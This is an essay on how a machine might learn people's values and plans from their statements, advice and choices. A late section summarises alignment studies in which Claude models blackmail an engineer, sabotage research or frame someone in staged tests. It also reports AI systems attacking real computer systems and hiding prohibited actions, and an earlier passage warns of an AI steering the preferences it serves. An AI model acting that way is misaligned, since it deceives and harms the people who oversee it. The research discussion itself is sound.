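In the reward-rational choice framework, Jeon and colleagues interpret human behaviour, including language, as a choice from a set of options. Because a reward function scores robot behaviour rather than sentences, the designer uses a *grounding function* to translate an instruction into robot behaviour, usually all the behaviours that comply with it, weighted equally. Under the exponential choice model, a person is then more likely to give an instruction if those behaviours have a higher average reward.

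The sum in the model's denominator matters because it includes what the person could have said instead. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still all day. But someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and a learner that considers this alternative will conclude that the robot is meant to go somewhere. A learner also shouldn't treat "good" as a fixed amount of reward, because people praise or scold a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected.

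Ana's remark that she doesn't lend to her staff is not an instruction, so a learner has to ground it in what Ana will do and not in what a robot should do. If the hidden quantity is her plan, the learner also can't score the remark by the reward it would bring, because a plan says which acts to do without saying how good they are. It can ask instead how well the remark describes the plan, and what else Ana gains or loses by making it. A simple model of this is

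$$P(u \mid q) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\text{fit}(u,q) - \text{effort}(u) + \text{image}(u)]\big)$$

for a statement $u$ and a plan $q$, where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Fit measures how often the statement correctly describes what Ana plans to do, over the situations she has in mind. Effort grows with the length of the statement, and image is what she gains in other people's eyes by making it.

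### Scope and unstated exceptions

Suppose Ana says, "I don't lend money to my staff." She could as easily have said "to anyone at work", so the learner can infer that she would probably still lend to other colleagues. It is harder to tell whether she allows exceptions. Perhaps she would lend to a staff member whom the company had paid late, but didn't think this worth mentioning.

In the model, how informative Ana's silence about an exception is depends on how many requests the exception covers. This example ignores image for now, sets $\beta = 1$, and defines fit as 10 times the share of requests that the statement gets right. Mentioning the exception subtracts 1 for effort. Suppose late wages cause 2% of requests. If Ana makes the exception, the short rule scores 9.8 and the longer rule scores 9, so she states the short rule 69% of the time. If she makes no exception, she states it 77%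 of the time. The table compares these results with those for an exception that covers 30% of requests, such as one for very small sums.

| Share of requests the exception covers | States the short rule if she makes no exception | States the short rule if she makes the exception | Odds the short rule gives against an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 69% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30% | 98% | 12% | 8 to 1 |

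An unqualified rule is therefore good evidence against common exceptions but almost no evidence against rare ones. Ana may also never have thought about late wages, in which case her plan doesn't cover them and analyzing her wording can't show what she planned.

Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar problem with reward functions that engineers write by hand. An engineer keeps a reward function because it works in the training environments, but even an engineer who tries to cover everything will miss some situations. The learner should therefore trust the function in the training environments and treat it elsewhere as a clue to what the engineer wanted. It could likewise treat Ana's rule as reliable for the ordinary requests she had in mind and as a clue about other requests.

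It can also ask her about the unusual case, and should describe that case in detail. In the second experiment of *What we say and what we do*, people's answers to a hypothetical moral problem came closer to real behaviour as the researchers gave them more of the context. It is better to ask "Would you lend to Sam, whose rent is due on Friday and whose wages are late because of our mistake?" than "Do you allow any exceptions?"

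The image term can matter more than the other two. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a slogan such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" may signal loyalty to a group or summarise a considered position. The words don't show which, but a learner may have information about who was listening. Suppose that in private, 80% of people who plan to report a colleague's false expenses say they would, as do 10% of people with no such plan. People with the plan are then 8 times as likely to make the statement as people without it. In front of the boss, the figures might be 95% and 60%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6.

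Statements that make the speaker look bad should count as stronger evidence of the speaker's plans. Ana looks unkind when she tells her staff that she won't lend to them, which suggests that she means it. But she may be saying it to discourage requests, and might still help someone who asked anyway.

When a learner has several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities together, which is correct only if the signals are independent given the reward. Repeated statements of a rule, like Ana's repeated answers about the loan, are seldom independent. A learner might find out more from Ana's decision to state a rule at all. Jeon and colleagues note that people who switch a robot off have also chosen not to correct it, so the kind of feedback they give is also informative. If Ana answers a request with a rule when she could simply have declined, she probably wants her answer to cover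 the next request too.

### Advice and the adviser's own tastes

A friend asks Tom whether to take an evening course, and Tom says, "In your place I wouldn't." Like any "if I were you", this may express a plan for being his friend, with the friend's liking for classrooms, or a plan for having his friend's job while still dreading exams himself.

In a simple observation model, Tom's advice gives his own tastes a weight $m$ between 0 and 1 and his friend's tastes the remaining $1-m$. If the course would be worth $-4$ to Tom and 2 to his friend, its score is $-4m + 2(1-m) = 2 - 6m$, which is negative when $m$ is above one third. So if Tom knows what his friend likes and still advises against the course, his own tastes have more than a third of the weight. The learner can test whether Tom's tastes affect his advice by asking what he would tell someone who loved exams. If his advice never changes,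 either his own tastes always influence it or he thinks the course is a bad idea for everyone.

*Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012) provides some evidence on how far advisers adapt to the person they are advising. Students advised someone who had to choose Ben or Adam as a partner for an assignment. Ben usually finished on time but didn't always make people feel comfortable giving their opinions, and Adam was the reverse. When the person was unsure but leaned towards Adam, 70% of advisers recommended Adam, compared with 50% when the person leaned towards Ben. If advisers had simply deferred, these figures would have been 100% and 0%, so they took some account of the person's leaning but often recommended against it.

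The paper's main finding is that people advise others to follow their ideals more often than they follow their own. In each comparison, one group of students gave advice and another made or recalled choices.

| Decision | Advised the idealistic option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam or Ben, as a partner | 76% | 52% |
| Medical school or a well-paid job | 69% | 43% |
| Volunteering for unpaid experiments | 100% | 36% |
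| A real dilemma the student recalled | 51% | 35% |

Students faced what seemed to be a real decision about volunteering. During an online guessing game, another player, who was secretly working for the researchers, asked them either to help a doctoral student by taking part in unpaid experiments or to advise her on whether she should help. When the experiments were the following week, advisers recommended giving 44 minutes on average, while choosers offered 6. When the experiments were three months away and the volunteer would probably never be called, advisers recommended 39 minutes and choosers offered 27. People's own plans for a remote and unlikely event were therefore closer to the advice they gave others, though we can't tell whether the delay or the low probability was responsible.

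Danziger and colleagues think that advisers see a decision from further away, and so think more about why to do something than about how. Two experiments with the medical school dilemma support this. In one, advisers who had just answered a series of "how" questions about staying healthy recommended medical school only 45% of the time. In the other, 54% of advisers who first imagined what they would choose themselves recommended it, compared with 75% of those who first imagined what they would advise. So people who say "in your place I would" may not have imagined being in that place. The volunteering result probably also has a simpler cause, which is that the advisers were committing someone else's evening and would have found it awkward to tell one student not to help another.

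Advice is clearly worse evidence of behaviour. Everyone recommended volunteering, so their advice couldn't be used to predict which of them would volunteer. Whether advice is better evidence of values depends on what a learner wants to know. On a scale from 0 to 10, advisers rated a partner who creates a good atmosphere at 7.7 and one who finishes on time at 6.9. Choosers rated them at 6.8 and 7.4, so both groups cared about both qualities. Advice seems to be good evidence of which goals a person endorses when they aren't thinking about the downsides. But how much someone would give up for a goal is part of how much they value it, and advisers are a poor guide to this because they had barely considered the downsides. No student both advised and chose, so nobody knows whether those who gave the most idealistic advice would also have made the most idealistic choices.

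Advice can be biased in different directions, so a learner can't correct for this by making all advice a little less idealistic. According to Dana and Cain's *Advice versus choice*, even well-meant advice tends to be too cautious, and sensible-sounding remedies such as making advisers accountable can make it worse. Yet Danziger and colleagues cite studies in which people were bolder on others' behalf, for instance in urging them to ask someone out. Some advisers also have an interest in the outcome. In *Advice-Giving under Conflict of Interest*, advisers made more selfish recommendations to an anonymous recipient when the researchers added a third, inferior option. An observation model for advice therefore has to include what the adviser stands to gain, which options were available, and whose tastes the adviser had in mind.

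### Does deliberation uncover a plan or create one?

People often revise their answers when they have time to think and someone to talk to. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment in which James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues. These voters and a control group that didn't attend answered the same questions before and after the weekend. Compared with the control group, the voters who attended changed their policy views considerably, and the views of the two parties' supporters moved closer together.

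Comparison with the control group makes it reasonable to attribute the change to the weekend. But the results don't show whether the voters discovered what their existing values implied or formed new views while among strangers. A lasting change wouldn't settle this either, because new opinions can last as long as old ones.

We can use Gibbard's idea of complete plans to tell whether deliberation uncovers a plan or creates one. If Ana's earlier decisions already commit her to an answer, as with the £200 wallet, she uncovers her plan by thinking about it. If they leave several answers open, she creates one. Most deliberation probably does some of each. When Ana first considers late wages, her earlier decisions may rule out ignoring the problem but leave open whether she should lend the money herself or make the company pay.

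When a person hasn't settled on an answer, the learner's questions can help shape it. Suppose a machine says to Ana, "It sounds as though fairness to the whole team matters most to you." She may agree because it is true, because it is flattering or because objecting would take effort. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system can mistake its own suggestions for the user's values in this way, since it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from what they merely accepted. Like a statement in front of the boss, Ana's agreement is then weak evidence, because she might well have said yes either way. The learner should ask open questions first, keep track of who introduced each idea, and sometimes suggest the opposite to see whether she agrees with that too.

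The problem is worse if the machine benefits from particular answers. A machine that does well by satisfying Ana's preferences could do even better by talking her into preferences that are easy to satisfy. *Models of preferences in distant situations* raises this concern about an AI that can influence the preferences it will later maximise. If the AI brings someone into an unfamiliar situation and adopts whatever they come to prefer there, it can shape those preferences by choosing how they get there. But if it holds them to their current preferences, they may come to resent their past self.

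### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors. Armstrong has also proposed a way to define people's answers before anyone has steered them. *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the premise that people have few preferences in mind at any moment but can quickly bring others to mind. A hypothetical is any short prompt, such as an email or a friend's question, that would make a person picture a situation and judge, silently or aloud, that one version of it is better than another.

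The machine should try to estimate how Ana would have reacted to each prompt that might have reached her in a given week, if that prompt had been the first. Most of these reactions never happen. No earlier question can influence any of them, because each prompt is treated as the first.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. Their answers vary with the time of day and with whether the question describes the violin as handmade. A learner that had all these answers could average them, or give more weight to the evening answers if the person identifies with their evening self. In practice, it gets one or two answers before the questions change the person's attitude to the violin. It would have to learn from other purchases how time of day and wording affect this person, then correct those answers accordingly.

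A commenter on the post questions whether the later answers are the contaminated ones, since people's opinions usually improve as they think. The objection is fair because Armstrong's definition, which protects people from manipulation by staying close to their first reactions, also discards what they would have learned by thinking longer.

Some of the prompts are about matters the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Another reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, and Armstrong replied, "a bit of both". He expects these answers to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions, but not to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

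The method works best for situations that a person has no plan for. The questions should draw out one comparison at a time. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of sacrificing a life to save a holy relic. One person thinks no object is worth a life, while another thinks a relic that millions have worshipped is worth one. A machine that collects many such judgments still has to weigh them against each other. But Ana has already weighed her sympathy for a tearful colleague against her reasons for refusing, and her plan is the result. A machine that recorded only her separate judgments would have to repeat the weighing and might reach a different answer.

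### Asking for values with their reasons

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to find out what people pay attention to when they choose. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend in might check which places are open and which are intimate enough for a proper talk. Under the paper's definition, only intimacy is a value, because the person cares about it for its own sake, while opening hours are just a practical requirement.

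Edelman and colleagues used a GPT-4 chatbot to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult message. In one of the three available messages, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what to do. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protected, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The interviews produced a "values card" for 97% of participants, listing what they would attend to. Edelman and colleagues report that some participants who at first wanted to answer with the Bible's teaching later mentioned chances for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience.

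Asking what a rule protects is a good way to find unstated exceptions. If Ana says she doesn't lend to her staff because she doesn't want them to feel indebted to her, the learner can guess that she might help someone get wages the company already owes them. But the rule would not appear on her values card, because it is only a means to something else. A machine with only the card might see that she cares about people in trouble and encourage her to lend to the next employee who cried. A helper therefore needs to know her plans as well as the values behind them.

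In the next stage, participants read stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. To choose the top values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which here favours values that people judged wiser than other highly ranked values. The value most common among women who had considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more people took part, even though it fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

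Afterwards, 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers didn't measure people's values beforehand, so we can't tell from these figures whether the interviews uncovered values people already held or gave them new ones. Participants also endorsed values that people had expressed about other messages (38.3%) about as often as values expressed about the message they had chosen (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply to new situations, but perhaps the cards were so agreeable that people would have endorsed them for almost anything.

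A bigger worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change of values would look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by writing an equally persuasive story about the opposite change and counting how many people approve of it, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck used reversed rules. The participants were also judging fictional people and a chatbot's replies. If this resembles giving advice, their answers may be more idealistic than their own choices would be.

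All three researchers also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which argues more generally for "thick" models of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already objected that preferences fail to capture the thick content of people's values. A ranking can record that someone puts honesty above tact, but not that the reason is that honesty makes trust possible. Plain text can record reasons but can be too vague, since an instruction to be helpful doesn't specify whether a machine should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

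A thick model restricts what can count as a value. It might require that a value be part of living well, or that it correct an omission in the value it replaces. A learner could then exclude compulsive scrolling from a user's values, and could distinguish growth in those values from drift. These restrictions are normative assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner can't avoid, and a thick model has the advantage of making them explicit. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical. They also list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is helping someone think through a decision or subtly manipulating them.

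### From what someone would plan to what to do

The philosopher June Ku proposes a method that doesn't require an interview. Ku's *MetaEthical.AI* supposes a computer with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. The computer looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's causal workings, summarises the person's behaviour compactly and depicts the person as being as reasonable as possible. That procedure includes higher-order criteria, which the person uses to decide what to value and how to decide. The computer then works out what these criteria imply, including conclusions the person has never reached.

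This could show whether Ana's loan came from the criteria she uses to revise her rules or bypassed them. Requiring an explanation to match how the brain works also rules out some perverse explanations that fit only behaviour, and a machine that asks no questions can't influence people's answers. But nobody has such a model of a brain, so Ku's proposal defines what a machine should look for but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

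Suppose the machine did find that Ana, after full reflection, would refuse the loan. Gibbard would call this a psychological fact about what Ana would plan under certain conditions, whereas answering the question of what to do requires a plan. In his Berkeley lectures, he explains how people get from such a fact to a plan. In his example, two canoes have capsized, and a father on the bank can save either his own daughter, who is further away, or two children of strangers. If you established that in ideal conditions you would judge that he ought to save his daughter, it would seem to follow that he ought to.

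Gibbard thinks this conclusion depends on the word "ideal". The conditions might include having full information, taking it in vividly, and being alert, engaged and dispassionate. Calling them ideal means planning to trust the judgments you would make in them, and trusting a judgment means being disposed to make it your own. Someone who doesn't trust judgments made in those conditions can accept the psychological finding and still wonder what the father ought to do.

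The gap is sometimes easy to cross. If you are driving, late for work, and will kill a child unless you stop, you don't need a theory to conclude that you ought to stop. Gibbard says that if people were equally sure when to trust their own judgment, the difficult parts of ethics would become questions for psychology, but he doesn't think we are that sure yet. Still, everyone has to trust their own judgment to some extent, because planning over time requires relying on earlier conclusions without rethinking them all. A planner also has to accept that some of those conclusions will conflict and have to be given up.

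Gibbard's examples of ideal conditions conflict in Ana's case. She would take in the information more vividly with the borrower in front of her, but she would be more dispassionate the next morning. If she would lend in the room and refuse in the morning, a machine could have both facts and still have no basis for choosing which to act on. It could ask which judgment she trusts more, but her answer would be another fact about her and would not settle the question. And nobody would want the machine to carry out a swindler's plans, however well he had reflected on them. The people who build and use the machine have to decide whose reflection it should rely on, and under what conditions.

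## Does learning plans change what a system does in new situations?

There would be no need to collect Ana's plans if a machine that knew them always acted the same as one that had only watched her lend. An experiment with three learners could test this. The first would learn from people's choices, the second from their plans, and the third from some of each. All three would then act for the same people in situations new to both the people and the learners.

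### What a direct test would need

Each learner should get the same amount of evidence. An hour of Ana's choices plus an hour of her plans will probably beat an hour of either because it is more data, so the third learner should get half an hour of each. The test situations also have to differ meaningfully from the ones the learner has seen. Predicting a loan of sixty pounds after watching loans of fifty is hardly a test. Tom's short contract is a better one because it distinguishes between rewards that fit his record equally well.

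The experimenters also have to decide what counts as a right answer, which can change which learner scores higher. Suppose Ana becomes a manager and ten of her staff ask for loans in the first year. She lends to six and refuses four. Looking back, she stands by the four refusals and the two loans to people whose wages were late, but thinks she should have refused the other four. A learner that had only seen her lend to colleagues would output "lend" every time, matching six of her actual decisions but only two of the decisions she now thinks were right. A learner that knew only her rule would output "refuse" every time, matching four of her actual decisions and eight of the ones she now thinks were right.

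| Learner | Predicts what Ana does | Matches what she later stands by |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen only her choices | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Knows only her rule | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A learner with both kinds of evidence could do well by either standard, but it would have to give a separate answer for each. It might predict that Ana will lend to anyone in tears, but recommend that she lend only when wages are late.

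People who reflect on a conflict between their plan and their choices may keep the choices. In one of Herweg and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a conflict between a rule and a choice dropped the rule about three times as often as they changed the choice. If Ana came to think that all six loans were right, the learner trained on her lending choices would do better by both standards.

Measuring reflection by asking people for their verdicts can also easily make the plans look better than they are. Ana gives both her plan and her later verdict in answer to questions, so they may agree only because she likes to sound prudent. The experimenters could instead ask whether she would pay five pounds to undo a loan.

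### The closest experiment so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test in full. Ellis and Huang (2026) came closest in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They gave one AI agent a person's choices and another that person's written instructions. The 267 participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an agent that would later choose lotteries for them. Both agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. Finally, participants made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions.

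The agent given the choices predicted 74% of the new choices correctly, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. This difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a decision per person. Giving an agent just two of the original choices was enough to match the accuracy of the agent given the instructions, so much of the accuracy probably came from what Claude already knew about how people choose lotteries. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest.

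The instructions seem to work poorly because people write them badly. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write instructions in the same setting, an agent that followed them did about as well as the agent with the choices. Participants also couldn't tell which agent served them better. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two, they picked the more accurate one about half the time.

These results provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations, because the second set of lotteries closely resembled the first. The researchers multiplied the prizes by ten in two of the pairs and altered most of the others only slightly. They also scored the agents only on predicting choices. But the agents' decisions could determine participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason to describe how they *wanted* an agent to choose, even if they didn't always choose that way themselves.

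This matters most for people who often made choices like the ones Savage corrected. Both agents predicted these people less well, and the drop in accuracy was larger for the agent with the instructions. If someone writes "always go for the higher average" and then takes the safe option, the agent that followed the instruction predicted wrongly, but it may have chosen the option the person would stand by. Nobody asked these people which option that was. When the instructions and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the result of a three-learner test would depend partly on which model the learners used.

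Other recent papers use similar terms but address different questions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) and *Mind the Gap* (2026) compare language models' stated values with their choices in concrete dilemmas, so they study the models themselves and don't involve anyone's plans. *General Social Agents* (2025) tests simulated people in settings for which the simulations have no data, but their instructions come from theories of behaviour, not from the people they imitate.

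### Inferring values from other values

A learner in a new situation has to use what it knows about a person to infer what they would want in a case it has never seen them deal with. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. For example, most people have never had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. Music services can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but that method fails when the situation is very personal or unprecedented.

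De Font-Reaulx's solution is that people value many things for the sake of other things. You can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight because you know he wants to stay healthy, even if you know nothing else about him. Likewise, if a learner knows that Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes vaccination helps, it can infer that she values being vaccinated. It can also infer that she wants to avoid flu from seeing her get vaccinated.

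The paper gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. $\text{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$, by the person's own beliefs about what causes what. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks her chance of catching it is 10% with the vaccine and 40% without. Vaccination is then worth $-1 - (-4) = 3$ to her. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

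A learner that treats being vaccinated as rewarding in itself would keep booking appointments for her after that. It would also have no reason to think she'd like a pill that prevents flu. De Font-Reaulx attributes both failures to utility functions, which, like rankings, leave out a person's reasons.

Ana's loans are a harder test, because two of her values conflict. She wants to help people who are short of money, and she doesn't want them to feel indebted to her. Suppose being short is worth −5 in her eyes and a feeling of debt is worth $-x$, where the learner doesn't know $x$. Help of any kind lowers the chance that the person stays short from 90% to 10%, which is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. A loan between equals leaves the borrower feeling indebted 20% of the time and a loan from the boss 80% of the time. Now Ana's employer introduces salary advances that managers have to approve, and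 she thinks these would make staff feel indebted to her only 10% of the time. Leaving aside the cost of the money to Ana, the three kinds of help are worth

$$4 - 0.2x, \qquad 4 - 0.8x, \qquad 4 - 0.1x.$$

Ana has lent to colleagues, so $4 - 0.2x$ is positive and $x$ is below 20. She plans to lend nothing to her staff, so $4 - 0.8x$ is negative and $x$ is above 5.

| Evidence | What it shows about $x$ | Lend as a manager? | Approve a salary advance? |
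|---|---|---|---|
| Her loans to colleagues | Below 20 | Unsettled | Yes |
| Her plan for her staff | Above 5 | No | Unsettled |
| Both | Between 5 and 20 | No | Yes |

In this example, the learner needs Ana's choices to decide about the salary advance and her plan to decide about the loan, so only a learner with both knows what to do in each case. But every row depends on knowing *why* Ana lends and refuses. Without her reasons, the learner would have a record of lending and a rule against lending to staff, and would have to guess which of them a salary advance resembles more. If her reason for the rule is that she doesn't want to know about her staff's finances, approving advances would be as bad as lending. So the argument supports learning people's reasons, which helps a learner that watches choices as much as one that asks for plans. Plans have an advantage only because people can usually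 say what their plans are for.

De Font-Reaulx infers that a machine should fairly easily learn normal human attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened, because such catastrophes would destroy so much else that people care about. That is plausible, but the scorpion and the catastrophe are easy cases because nothing counts in their favour. It is much harder to work out how much people would give up to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. In Ana's case too, the learner knew from the start which option each value favoured, and the table had gaps because the learner didn't know how much each value mattered. Edelman and colleagues also expect a model that includes the justifications behind people's values to guide decisions in new situations better than a ranking can, but they haven't yet shown this.

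The formula uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless. Suppose the true rate at which a loan from the boss leaves staff feeling indebted is only 10%. A machine should use Ana's mistaken belief to predict that she will refuse to lend, but she would lend if she knew the truth. The machine doesn't have to choose between her refusal and her informed choice straight away, since it can first tell her the true rate.

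### Teaching a language model reasons instead of examples

Experiments in training language models give indirect evidence that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. In these tests, a model works as an agent that can advance its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

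The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of examples, so its reasoning seems to have caused the larger drop.

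Training on very different material then produced an equally large improvement. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This training took 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate automated audit that looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training a model to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. This is dangerous because developers could mistake a good score for a well-behaved model.

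Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs acting admirably. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Giving advice isn't enough by itself, however. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice in the training conversations to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than before training. The researchers think the rewritten advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but they admit they don't fully understand several of their results. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

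This research trains a model on values that Anthropic chose, and it succeeds if Claude behaves as Anthropic wants. It doesn't infer a person's plans or test whether Claude has understood someone correctly. A list of Ana's refusals resembles the bare examples, while her rule and the reasons for it resemble the examples with explanations. If this parallel holds, a learner that knows her reasons should better handle requests she has never received. But if it has inferred the wrong reasons, it could apply them just as widely.

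Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, is less encouraging about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in a narrow range of settings. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Both reports can be true, because some methods can generalise well on some tests while most training does not generalise far. But Lindsey wrote seven months later, when Anthropic had been using the better methods on its models for some time, so those methods evidently haven't solved the problem.

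Training aimed at particular tests can carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised ways of training a model out of ten faults, including deception and flattery, guided by its scores on public tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. How well training generalises therefore depends on the variety and quality of the cases, as well as on whether it teaches principles or cases. Similarly, a learner watching Tom needed to see him on contracts of different lengths.

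### Ranking posts by clicks or by what users want to see

Social media companies have long learned from people's choices, on a far larger scale than any experiment. Their algorithms predict which posts a user will like, share, reply to or linger on, and show more of those. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts an algorithm selects with what users say they want to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

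Overall, users liked the algorithm's posts slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the ratings normally vary.) But among political posts, they liked the algorithm's selection less, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about that side. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses their posts, so for political posts, attention is a poor guide to what people say they want.

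Milli and colleagues then made a third list for each user, containing the ten posts out of about twenty that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the algorithm's list, but also fewer posts from the other political side. It removed hostility towards the user's own side and left hostility towards the other side about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of less hostile ones, the list contained much less hostility, without increasing the share of posts from the user's own side.

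Nobody used this third list, and about half of the posts available for it were ones the algorithm had already picked. A more basic limitation for comparing learners is that the researchers ranked each post by the user's own answer about that post, so they didn't have to predict anything. Their experiment shows that the two targets differ, but not that a machine could predict the second one for new posts. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict. An answer about a post that someone has just read is also a reaction to it, not a plan for what to read.

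A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), measured something closer to a plan. It asked 715 American users of X about their general values, such as tradition, caring and independence, then checked which values appeared in posts from the accounts each person followed and which of those posts the algorithm promoted. People's stated values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values the algorithm promoted. The algorithm therefore tended to promote posts that conflicted with the values people said they held.

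Following an account is a choice too, so the contrast isn't simply between words and deeds. It is a choice about what to see later, and people can make it when they are calmer than when they answer an infuriating post. Likes and reposts also matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched those values much less, and among Democrats they went slightly against them, presumably because people often reply to disagree. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike are then shown more of them, but they haven't tested this directly and had records of only 149 people's likes, reposts and replies.

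A better observation model, one that allowed for replies made in anger, might fix part of this without asking anyone for a plan. It would be hard to build because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships behaves the same way whether the motive is ambition or pressure from other people. The survey answers help by giving the platform some idea of which kinds of behaviour to discount.

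### Where the two learners should diverge most

The two learners should mostly agree in familiar situations, and Ellis and Huang's gap of three percentage points may be typical. But most decisions are made in familiar situations, so the average gap can be small even if the learners differ in important ways in unfamiliar ones.

Rare decisions with high stakes have little effect on a score that counts every decision equally. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions for someone, five of them serious, and a mistake in a serious decision does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A system that learns from the person's choices gets 95% of the ordinary decisions right but only half of the serious ones, because its data include no similar situations. A system that learns from the person's plans gets 92% of the ordinary decisions and 80% of the serious ones right.

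| Learner | Expected mistakes | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| From choices | 52 | 300 |
| From plans | 81 | 180 |

The system that learns from choices makes far fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are much more harmful. These figures are invented, and the 80% may be too high, since hardly anyone has experience of choosing between treatments for a fatal illness. But the system that learns from choices has no record of such a decision either, and many of these decisions can't be undone, unlike a click on a post. A system with time to ask should use the plan to decide what to ask, rather than act on it without checking.

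Temptation has a different effect, because the situations are common and the learners' conclusions diverge as evidence accumulates. Suppose Tom plans to be asleep by eleven but watches another episode whenever one starts automatically. After a hundred late nights, a learner that infers his preferences from his choices alone will infer with near certainty that he wants the next episode, and it will correctly predict what he does. A learner given his plan will offer to turn off automatic play. The first learner does better if the experimenters score predictions, and its lead grows every night, but the second does better if they ask Tom what he endorses. This assumes that he still rejects the late nights while he is watching and not only the next morning. A third learner, given both the plan and the record of late nights, could infer that he needs help to keep the plan.

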